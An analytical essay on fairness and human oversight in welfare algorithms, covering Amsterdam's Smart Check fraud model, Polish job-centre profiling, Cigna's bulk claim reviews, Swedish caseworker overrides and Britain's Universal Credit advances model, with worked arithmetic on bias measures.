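When someone applies for social assistance in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and either processes it as usual or sends it to the city's investigators. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would make this choice instead. During development, the city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly sent for investigation, which gave it a human baseline for judging the model. Agencies rarely do this before deploying a model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are also scarce.

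### What the city built

Investigators can request applicants' bank statements, summon them to city hall and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that preventing debt mattered more to the city than catching fraudsters, because applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess.

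Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature, such as the applicant's assets. Each curve turns a value into points, and the model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Staff can therefore see how much each feature contributed. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model through a public records request, found that it used 15 features and flagged applications scoring above 0.56. The features included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

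The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, staff flagged only about 7% of people. Presumably somebody had already found most of the training cases suspicious, so the model learned to separate justified suspicions from unjustified ones. The city then used it to find suspicious applications among mostly ordinary ones.

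A score can change its meaning in such a move. Imagine that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance in training data where half the cases were worth investigating. Those are odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, the starting odds fall from 1 to 7/93, or about 0.075:

new odds ≈ 1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%, so roughly ten in eleven applications at the threshold would be false alarms. The real shift may have been smaller, because 7% is the share of applications staff flagged, not the share that had problems. But Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold was too low when the model went live.

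### Four measures of the same flags

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. City staff decided which applications were "worth investigating", a label that covers mistakes as well as fraud.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
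| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

These percentages are enough to calculate how many applicants in each group were worth investigating. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, wrongly in 137 cases and rightly in 209. The 137 make up 25.86% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating, so that group numbers about 530 (137 ÷ 0.2586), and the other 470 were worth investigating. The same calculation for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants gives 403 not worth investigating and 597 worth investigating.

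| Per 1,000 applicants (rounded) | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

So staff had labelled about 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group as worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports does not say which dataset the figures describe, but shares this high resemble those in the training data, so the table is a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

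Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The outcome test, which compares hit rates, would therefore suggest that the model flagged Dutch applicants too readily.

### Why the measures conflict

The two groups had different shares of applicants worth investigating, so the city could not have equalised all four measures unless the model wrongly flagged nobody. Two of the measures are tied together:

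false positive share = false positive rate × share not worth investigating

The false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, is 25.86% × 0.530 = 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 43.88% × 0.403 = 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would be 13.7 ÷ 40.3, or 34%, still well above the Dutch rate of 26%. If it equalised the false positive rates at 25.86% instead, 10.4% of non-Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged, against 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Equalising either measure would therefore leave a bias in the other, against non-Dutch applicants in the first case and Dutch applicants in the second.

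Reducing bias by one definition need not increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it always will. Cancelling 144 correct flags and 40 wrong ones in the non-Dutch group would leave 209 correct and 137 wrong, exactly as in the Dutch group. Three of the four gaps would close, and the fourth, in false positive rates, would narrow from 18 points to 8. But 78% of the cancelled flags would be correct, compared with only 60% of the remaining ones, so the city would be discarding its more accurate flags. Raising the threshold normally removes the weakest flags first, which makes the remaining non-Dutch flags more accurate and widens the gap in the share of flags that are wrong.

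### The measure the city chose

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a decision tree from the University of Chicago to help staff choose a fairness measure. For a model whose flags can hurt people, the tree recommends comparing false positives, and the last step is to decide whose risk matters most. If it is everybody in the group, staff use the false positive share, which is the share of the whole group that was wrongly flagged. If it is the people who were flagged, they use the share of flags that are wrong. If it is people who did nothing wrong, they use the false positive rate, which is the share of those people who were flagged.

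Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the share of wrong flags because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency. The city had reasoned similarly about an earlier model for illegal holiday rentals, where it focused on errors because an investigation burdens a citizen.

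The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an agency needs to know only how many flags were wrong and how many people applied. The false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people who had done nothing wrong, which is unknown because nobody investigates them.

However, an applicant with a correct form has reason to care more about the false positive rate. In the example above, equal false positive shares would give that applicant a 34% risk of being wrongly flagged in one group and a 26% risk in the other. With equal shares, the risk is higher in the group where staff find problems in more of the applications.

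An earlier question in the tree is whether the labels can be trusted. The handbook says they can for most datasets. When they can't, it suggests methods such as checking whether changing a person's age would alter the model's output. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, which seems a good reason to have answered no.

### What the staff comparison found

The city tested the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center story, the model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than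 women.

The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff process it was supposed to improve on.

Bias can enter when caseworkers choose whom to send for investigation and when investigators reach a conclusion. The staff baseline depends on the caseworkers' choices, while the model learned from the investigators' conclusions, so the two can be biased in opposite directions even though the model learned from the staff's own files.

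The staff result also doesn't show that caseworkers went easy on non-Dutch applicants, because caseworkers can flag more of a group and still wrongly flag fewer of its members. A group's false positive share is the share of its members flagged, multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If caseworkers flag 8% of one group and are wrong half the time, they wrongly flag 4% of it. If they flag 10% of another group and are wrong 30% of the time, they wrongly flag only 3%.

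### Reweighting the past

The city could not fix the model by deleting nationality, which was never among its features. Instead it changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. A common formula is

weight = cases expected if nationality and label were unrelated ÷ actual cases

In a hypothetical example, 470 of 1,000 Western cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases are labelled worth investigating. That is 53.5% of all cases, so each group would have 535 labelled cases if the label were unrelated to nationality. Each labelled Western case therefore gets a weight of 535/470, or 1.14, and each labelled non-Western case gets 535/600, or 0.89. Cases without the label get a weight of 0.88 if they are Western and 1.16 if they are non-Western. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions. After this reweighting, a feature that predicted the label only because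 it was associated with nationality would no longer help the model, while one that predicted problems within both groups still would.

Reweighting makes sense if the difference in labels came from biased investigations. If the difference was real, the model learns something false about one group. The city had no independent labels it could use to find out which was true.

The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected from the arithmetic. The city did not try to correct other differences. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap.

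### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, puts it between April and July.

In the pilot, the bias reversed, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Overcorrection could explain the change for nationality, but less obviously for sex, which the city had not reweighted. The mix of applicants may also have changed between 2021 and 2023. The pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, which may reflect something about the applications or how investigators judged them, but nobody has tested this.

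Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would be 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6, which chance could easily produce. With rates of 25% and 30.5%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the absolute difference would be 5.5 points with a standard error of 2.2, and chance would be a much weaker explanation. The relative figure alone therefore cannot establish a reversal. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated, though the two accounts may well be based on the same numbers.

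The city had made fairness a condition of going ahead, and it ended the project because it was not sure the model met that condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April.

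### Was the model fairer and better than staff?

According to the Algorithm Register entry, Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. Before the pilot, the city had evidence for both claims. The reweighted model looked fairer on old applications, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city had chosen the reweighting because it worked on past data, so only new applications could provide a proper test. A city spokesperson also confirmed that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who did.

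Accounts of the pilot conflict. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed. These accounts can't both be right if they count false positives the same way. For example, if 55 of every 100 investigations find nothing, increasing the number of investigations from 100 to 130 at the same hit rate raises the number of people needlessly investigated from 55 to about 72. The platform may have counted errors differently, perhaps after staff had rejected some flags. As reported, the pilot gives little support to the claim that the model was better than staff.

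More investigations would also weaken the claim about fairness. A screening process that wrongly flags 10% of both men and women is more equal than one that wrongly flags 3% of men and 4% of women, but it makes both groups more likely to be wrongly flagged. Readers therefore have to consider the city's measure of equality together with the total number of wrong flags, particularly when staff flag about 7% of people and the model flags many more.

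Comparing the model directly with caseworkers during the pilot could have settled much of this. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model no more effective than the caseworkers, but the reporters' methodology explains that it had fully replaced the staff process, so the city could compare it only with earlier results. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Algorithm Register says that an enforcement employee checked each flag before an investigation began and that income staff could still refer applications the model had passed. These checks do not show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

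It also does not measure whether staff deferred to the model. An employee who knows the model has flagged an application may find grounds to agree. The city wrote work instructions and trained staff to prevent automation bias, and a second employee made the final decision on each benefit. The register calls this meaningful human intervention, but the entry does not report how many flags the first employee rejected or whether those rejections were right.

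The same problem affects the reference answers. In the earlier test, investigators re-examined applications because the model had flagged them, so they probably knew about the flags. A small bias in their judgements could change the result. If 40 of the 353 flags on non-Dutch applicants that appeared correct were mistakes, 217 of the 530 flags on this group would be wrong, or 41%. That exceeds the 39.6% for Dutch applicants, so all four measures would show non-Dutch applicants faring worse.

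Outsiders could check only part of the work. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent the city their tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. These covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood one at a time, which can hide bias against combinations of traits. For example, given 100 people in each group, a model might wrongly flag 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. The totals for men, women, Dutch people and migrants would all be 30, although migrant women would be wrongly flagged twice as often as migrant men. When the city re-ran its analysis, it also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered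 the numbers and judged the results substantively the same.

### The argument over trying at all

Amsterdam had reasons to improve its screening methods. Until 2007 it sent someone to every applicant's home. It later used a Fraud Scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Bodaar said Smart Check was meant to limit checks to the people who needed them. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

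The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the experiment. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour and thought that adjusting the model could not fix this. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

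Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, brought up the cost. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague what else the city could have done with the money, such as hiring more staff to contact people in person.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it was also a decision, because doing so returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her council had always said so. Berkers is right that the old process should be scrutinised too, but its bias does not by itself justify keeping the model, which had increased investigations without clearly finding problems more accurately.

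Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them until one is in place (Van Trigt, 2026). A ban would not remove the need to examine enforcement staff. Hart van Nederland's *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV* (2026) relays media reports that UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with bicultural surnames more often and more heavily, although UWV says the analysis behind the reports does not yet support any conclusions. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its own welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

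## Polish job centres and an American health insurer: counting overrides and timing reviews

Amsterdam's register entry does not include the number of model flags that staff rejected. Most agencies could find that number in their own logs, which often also record how long each case took. Both measures are easy to collect and cover every case instead of a sample, but neither shows whether staff were right.

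### How Polish job centres sorted people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories of help, called profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes a questionnaire with 24 items. The software filled in eight items, such as age, sex and time out of work, from existing records. For the other 16, a client counsellor interviewed the person and ticked answers from fixed lists. The software then calculated a score and proposed a profile.

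People in profile I had the best job prospects and could get a limited range of help. Those in profile II could get the widest range. Those in profile III, about a third of unemployed people, could not join the regular programmes, and few offices ran the special ones meant for them. There was no appeal procedure, so anyone with the wrong profile depended largely on the counsellor to change it. Although these decisions concerned training and job-search help rather than cash benefits, the counsellor was in much the same position as an adjudicator with a tool that recommends an outcome.

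### Why counsellors changed so few profiles

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so the option was no secret. Taken together, the two figures suggest that some counsellors used it much more than others. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many people and had changed each profile with the same probability of 0.58%, the share of counsellors with at least one change would have been

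1 − (1 − 0.0058)^234 ≈ 74%

The actual share was about 49%. Uneven caseloads could explain part of the difference, but staff habits probably differed too. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019) reports that in many areas staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while in others they used it as one part of a broader assessment. A national override rate averages these offices together, so it may describe few of them well.

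Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, and a green warning on the screen said that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect those changes later. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mainly to lack of time and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a German internet research institute, also reports that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

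Trust in the tool seems a weaker explanation, although some staff may well have trusted it. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff instead of offices, but in either case many were dissatisfied with a tool whose results staff nearly always accepted. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found that staff criticised the tool but were reluctant to override it, and traced this reluctance partly to policy and to how offices were run. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) notes in *How Context Matters* that research on over-reliance had mostly looked for its causes in the limits of human thinking.

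The remedy depends on why counsellors defer to the tool. A counsellor who accepts a doubtful profile to avoid paperwork is still deferring to it, but training on automation bias won't give her more time. An agency could measure the effect of the paperwork by requiring staff at randomly chosen offices to justify every decision, whether they accept or change the result, and comparing their override rates with those at other offices.

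### Overrides that never reach the log

Counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. The ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and its answer lists, so the questions sounded open-ended and the counsellor chose the listed answer that fitted each reply. For example, if someone agreed to commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being ready to commute.

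The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" when someone had no address, and poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation when the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to choose profile III for a homeless person first and then make sure they ended up in it, whatever the score.

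So some counsellors steered results towards the category they wanted. The 2022 study describes staff who worked around the tool without openly correcting it, and GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the person's expectations. This evidence doesn't show how common the practice was, but it could have far outnumbered the recorded overrides without being very common. If counsellors openly changed 6 profiles in 1,000 and steered another 60 through the answers they ticked, the log would show an override rate of 0.6%, although counsellors had determined the outcome in 6.6% of cases.

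Steering is a kind of independent judgement, and it may have helped people whose circumstances the questionnaire didn't cover. But it leaves no written reason for a supervisor to check, and a counsellor who looks down on certain people can use it just as easily. It also spoils the data for later tests of the tool. The tool's results would match the counsellors' judgements because the counsellors had supplied answers that produced those results.

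An agency can catch some steering if its software saves every version of the answers. Repeated edits that stop as soon as the result crosses a category boundary look suspicious, though some will be honest corrections. The saved versions won't expose a counsellor who ticks the convenient answer the first time. To find those cases, a second person would have to interview a random sample of people again and compare the answers.

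The Polish system ended for reasons that had little to do with override rates. AlgorithmWatch reports that the state audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court on a more formal point, and in 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

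### What review times can prove

The Polish software also recorded how long interviews took. The average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions.

That is plausible, but a counsellor may already know a lot about someone who has been coming to the office for a year. When profiling began, staff had to profile everybody on the register, including people they had met before. A short interview is therefore a good reason to examine an office more closely, but it does not prove that the counsellor failed to consider the case.

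Much shorter review times are harder to explain innocently. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software checked whether each claim was for a procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors could reject claims that failed this check in batches, without opening the patients' files.

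Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described the software as a simple way to match codes for routine, low-cost procedures and pay claims faster, and said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate.

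If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that the doctors did not review individual files, because nobody can open and read a medical record in that time. A few careful reviews would not change this. If one claim in every hundred had taken a full minute, the other 99 would have averaged 0.6 seconds. But the figure does not show that the refusals were wrong, since some claims would have failed under the policy whoever read them. Cigna mostly argues in reply that these claims did not need a close reading, which depends on the insurance policy and the law. A benefits agency has different rules, but the same inference from time would apply if an adjudicator signed off refusals in bulk.

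To use time as a measure, an agency needs to know the shortest time a real review can take. It can time experienced adjudicators as they open a file and read only the documents they need to decide the claim. Anyone who decides faster than that did not review the file in that session. They might have read it the day before, or a colleague might have prepared a full analysis for them to approve, so the agency should check for earlier work on the case.

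A long review time proves much less than a short one. A file can stay open through a phone call or a lunch break, and someone can spend ten minutes looking only for evidence that supports the tool. The share of decisions below the minimum time is more useful than the average, which can look adequate even when many reviews are too short. If half the decisions take 20 seconds and the other half take 10 minutes, the average is 5 minutes and 10 seconds.

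Where staff must type a justification to override, as they had to in Poland, overrides will take longer than accepted outputs even if staff think equally hard about every case. A difference in time therefore doesn't by itself show that staff thought harder about the cases they overrode.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

It is more useful to assess whether overrides led to better decisions. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tried to do this for the Swedish Public Employment Service, using 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. The service's tool predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months without help. It recommends that the person either search alone or join a support programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it.

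Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in about 13.5% of cases, more than 20 times the Polish rate. The 13.5% figure combines two very different patterns.

| Tool's recommendation | Decisions | Share in which caseworkers departed |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| Join a support programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

The second figure may overstate disagreement. No single field in the data records what the caseworker decided, so Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. Someone who was offered a place but never turned up could therefore count as a departure. But the count leaves out cases in which a caseworker corrected the tool's inputs and ran it again. About 5% of profilings at a first meeting changed the recommendation in this way.

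#### Comparing caseworkers with the tool

Jobseekers book a meeting online without knowing which caseworker they will get, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. Payroll tax records later show who found full-time work. If caseworkers are good at spotting people who can manage alone, those they leave to search alone should find jobs at a high rate. Comparisons between caseworkers have to hold constant the share of people left alone, because a caseworker who leaves only the strongest candidates alone will have a higher rate.

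The obstacle is that nobody knows how the people whom caseworkers sent to a programme would have done without it, which is known as the selective labels problem. Rambjer borrowed a solution from research on American bail judges. She took all jobseekers above a given score, whom the tool would have left alone, and compared how different caseworkers treated them. Suppose that caseworkers who left 80% of this group alone saw 60% of those people find work, and caseworkers who left 90% alone saw 58%. Extending a straight line through these points to 100% gives an estimate that 56% of the whole group would have found work without a programme. The method depends on the line staying straight, but many Swedish caseworkers left over 90% of people alone, so the line did not have to extend very far.

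With the same share of people left alone, those whom caseworkers chose to leave alone found work at a rate 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool's choices would have, but about 0.5 points higher than people picked at random. The tool's advantage over random choice was therefore only about 1.8 points, and caseworkers lost most of it by departing from the tool's choices. About 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool.

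This might be unfair to the caseworkers, who aimed to raise employment as well as to find the people most at risk. The person with the worst prospects may not be the one a programme would help most, so a caseworker could have good reasons to depart from the tool. Rambjer therefore also compared jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker who often departed from the tool with those whose caseworker rarely did. If departures helped, the first group should have found more work overall.

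Departing from the tool at the average rate, rather than always following it, was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point lower chance of full-time work within six months. After 12 months, the estimated difference in employment was smaller and could easily have been due to chance, although earnings were still about 3% lower. A short-term dip is expected because people on a programme have less time to look for jobs, but most of the loss came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes rather than how many they sent. Twelve months may be too short to see the benefits of a long training course.

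This second comparison also assumes that caseworkers who depart often are otherwise similar to their colleagues. If they were also worse at choosing the right programme, for example, the effect of those choices would be wrongly attributed to their departures. Among people sent to programmes, Rambjer found only a small link between departure rates and results, and it was not statistically significant.

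#### Information and noise

Some overrides reflected information that the tool lacked. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, the main coaching programme. Rambjer measured what share of the people they then left to search alone found full-time work within six months, and compared it with the 55.6% expected if caseworkers had picked jobseekers at random.

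| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | People | Difference from 55.6%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

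A new job that starts next month is valuable information, and a caseworker can learn about it just by asking. The second reason is the closest to a professional forecast. These forecasts were better than chance, but only 47 caseworkers gave this reason. The 55.6% benchmark also describes jobseekers in general, while most people recommended for this programme had been out of work for longer.

The next two reasons are eligibility rules, so these departures can't be used to judge whether the caseworker could predict anything. In the last row, caseworkers gave way to jobseekers who did not want the programme. There may be good reasons to respect a refusal, but these people were much less likely to find work, so giving way did not correct the tool's forecast. With all reasons combined, the difference from the benchmark was about one point, which could be due to chance. An evaluator who saw only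 that average would conclude that the departures were noise and miss the useful ones.

Rambjer concludes that caseworkers probably tried to balance the service's two aims but could not tell whom a programme would help. That fits the results, though some of the departures must also have happened because caseworkers respected jobseekers' wishes and the eligibility rules.

Caseworkers' departures from the tool's recommendations also narrowed the gap in programme places between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of Swedish-born people, while caseworkers sent 15.3% and 12.7%. Rambjer counts the tool's gap as a bias against Swedish-born people, because about 7 percentage points of it remained after she adjusted for the two groups' job prospects. By that measure the caseworkers were fairer. But Swedish-born jobseekers whose caseworkers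 departed from the tool more often were less likely to find work within six months, so the extra places may not have helped them. There was no clear effect on immigrants, although that estimate is too imprecise to show that the two groups fared differently.

Among jobseekers whose caseworker beat the tool, 42.7% found full-time work within six months, compared with 37.5% of those who met other caseworkers. This comparison is partly circular, because Rambjer had sorted caseworkers by how many of the people they left alone found work, and those people make up most of each caseload. It would be fairer to choose the best caseworkers from one half of the year and check their results in the other half. The caseworkers who beat the tool had no more experience than their colleagues, and they departed from it less often.

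A benefits agency has no payroll record to show whether a refusal was right, but it can have experts decide a random sample of overridden claims again without seeing the adjudicator's decision or the tool's output. If the experts agree with the adjudicator in 60 of 100 overrides and with the tool in 40, the overrides produced 20 more correct decisions than accepting the tool's output would have. The sample should also include claims where the adjudicator accepted the output, because a sample of overrides alone would miss any errors the adjudicator accepted.

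## Universal Credit advances in Britain: hiding the risk score from the decision-maker

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments. The model selects requests that a caseworker must review, and DWP adds a random sample of requests rated as low risk to the cases for review. Unlike the Polish counsellors and Swedish caseworkers, who saw the software's recommendation before they decided, the DWP caseworker sees no score and does not learn whether the model selected the case.

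### How a request reaches a caseworker

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment, so they can ask for an advance of up to that amount and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that fraud grew after applications moved online, with about 100,000 suspect claims in 18 months.

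The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP began using the model in May 2022. The model learned from past advances and their outcomes, and it estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. If the probability exceeds a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request, and the claimant has to find extra evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their wider Universal Credit claim.

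DWP describes the hidden score and the low-risk sample as protection against human bias. Other fraud controls also send requests for review, so a caseworker can't assume that a referral came from the model.

### What the design can reveal about deference

Caseworkers cannot follow a score they have not seen, so hiding it rules out one kind of deference and shows an evaluator how they decide without it. Suppose they refuse 29% of high-risk requests and 10% of low-risk ones. If they really cannot tell which requests the model scored as high-risk, the score did not cause the difference. Something in the requests affected both the model's score and the caseworkers' decisions.

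To measure deference, DWP would then have to show caseworkers the score on a random sample of requests. If caseworkers who saw the score refused 40% of high-risk requests and 6% of low-risk ones, the score would have raised refusals by 11 percentage points in the first group and lowered them by 4 in the second. DWP has not reported such a comparison. Hiding the score prevents caseworkers from deferring to it, but does not show how much they would defer if they saw it.

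Caseworkers can still defer to the referral itself. They know that DWP has stopped the payment, and may start looking for grounds to refuse. DWP could test for this by taking a random half of the low-risk sample and telling caseworkers that those requests came up in a random check. If caseworkers refused 6% of those requests and 10% of the other half, leaving the referral unexplained would have raised the refusal rate by 4 percentage points.

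The protection also depends on how many low-risk requests are in the queue and whether caseworkers know about them. If 95 of every 100 requests in the queue are high risk, a caseworker who assumes they all are will be right 95 times. DWP has not said what the proportion is. A caseworker who doesn't know about the random sample has no reason to doubt that every request in the queue is suspicious.

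#### Clues in the file

Even in a balanced queue, a caseworker might work out which requests the model picked. In 2024–25 the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. If a UK national's request in the queue were equally likely to be high or low risk, a non-UK national's would be high risk about 69% of the time (odds of about 2.27 to 1). A caseworker who noticed this pattern could use nationality as a rough substitute for the hidden score, and would then be more suspicious of non-UK nationals.

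DWP could test for this by asking caseworkers to guess, before they read the evidence, whether the model rated a request high or low risk. If they guessed "high" for 70% of the high-risk requests and 50% of the low-risk ones, the file would be revealing the score. The guess has to come before the evidence because anyone who has just found a forged payslip will guess "high".

### The fairness assessment for 2024 to 2025

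DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July of that year, compares groups at two points. The first is how often the model referred their requests, and the second is how often caseworkers refused payment after a referral. DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused. It reports each comparison as a relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = share of a group with the outcome ÷ share of the comparison group with it

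A value of 1 means the two groups have the same rate, and 2 means the first group's rate is twice as high. DWP uses the largest group as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
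| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. With so many requests, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so DWP also applies the four-fifths rule to judge their size. It calls a relative likelihood "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80).

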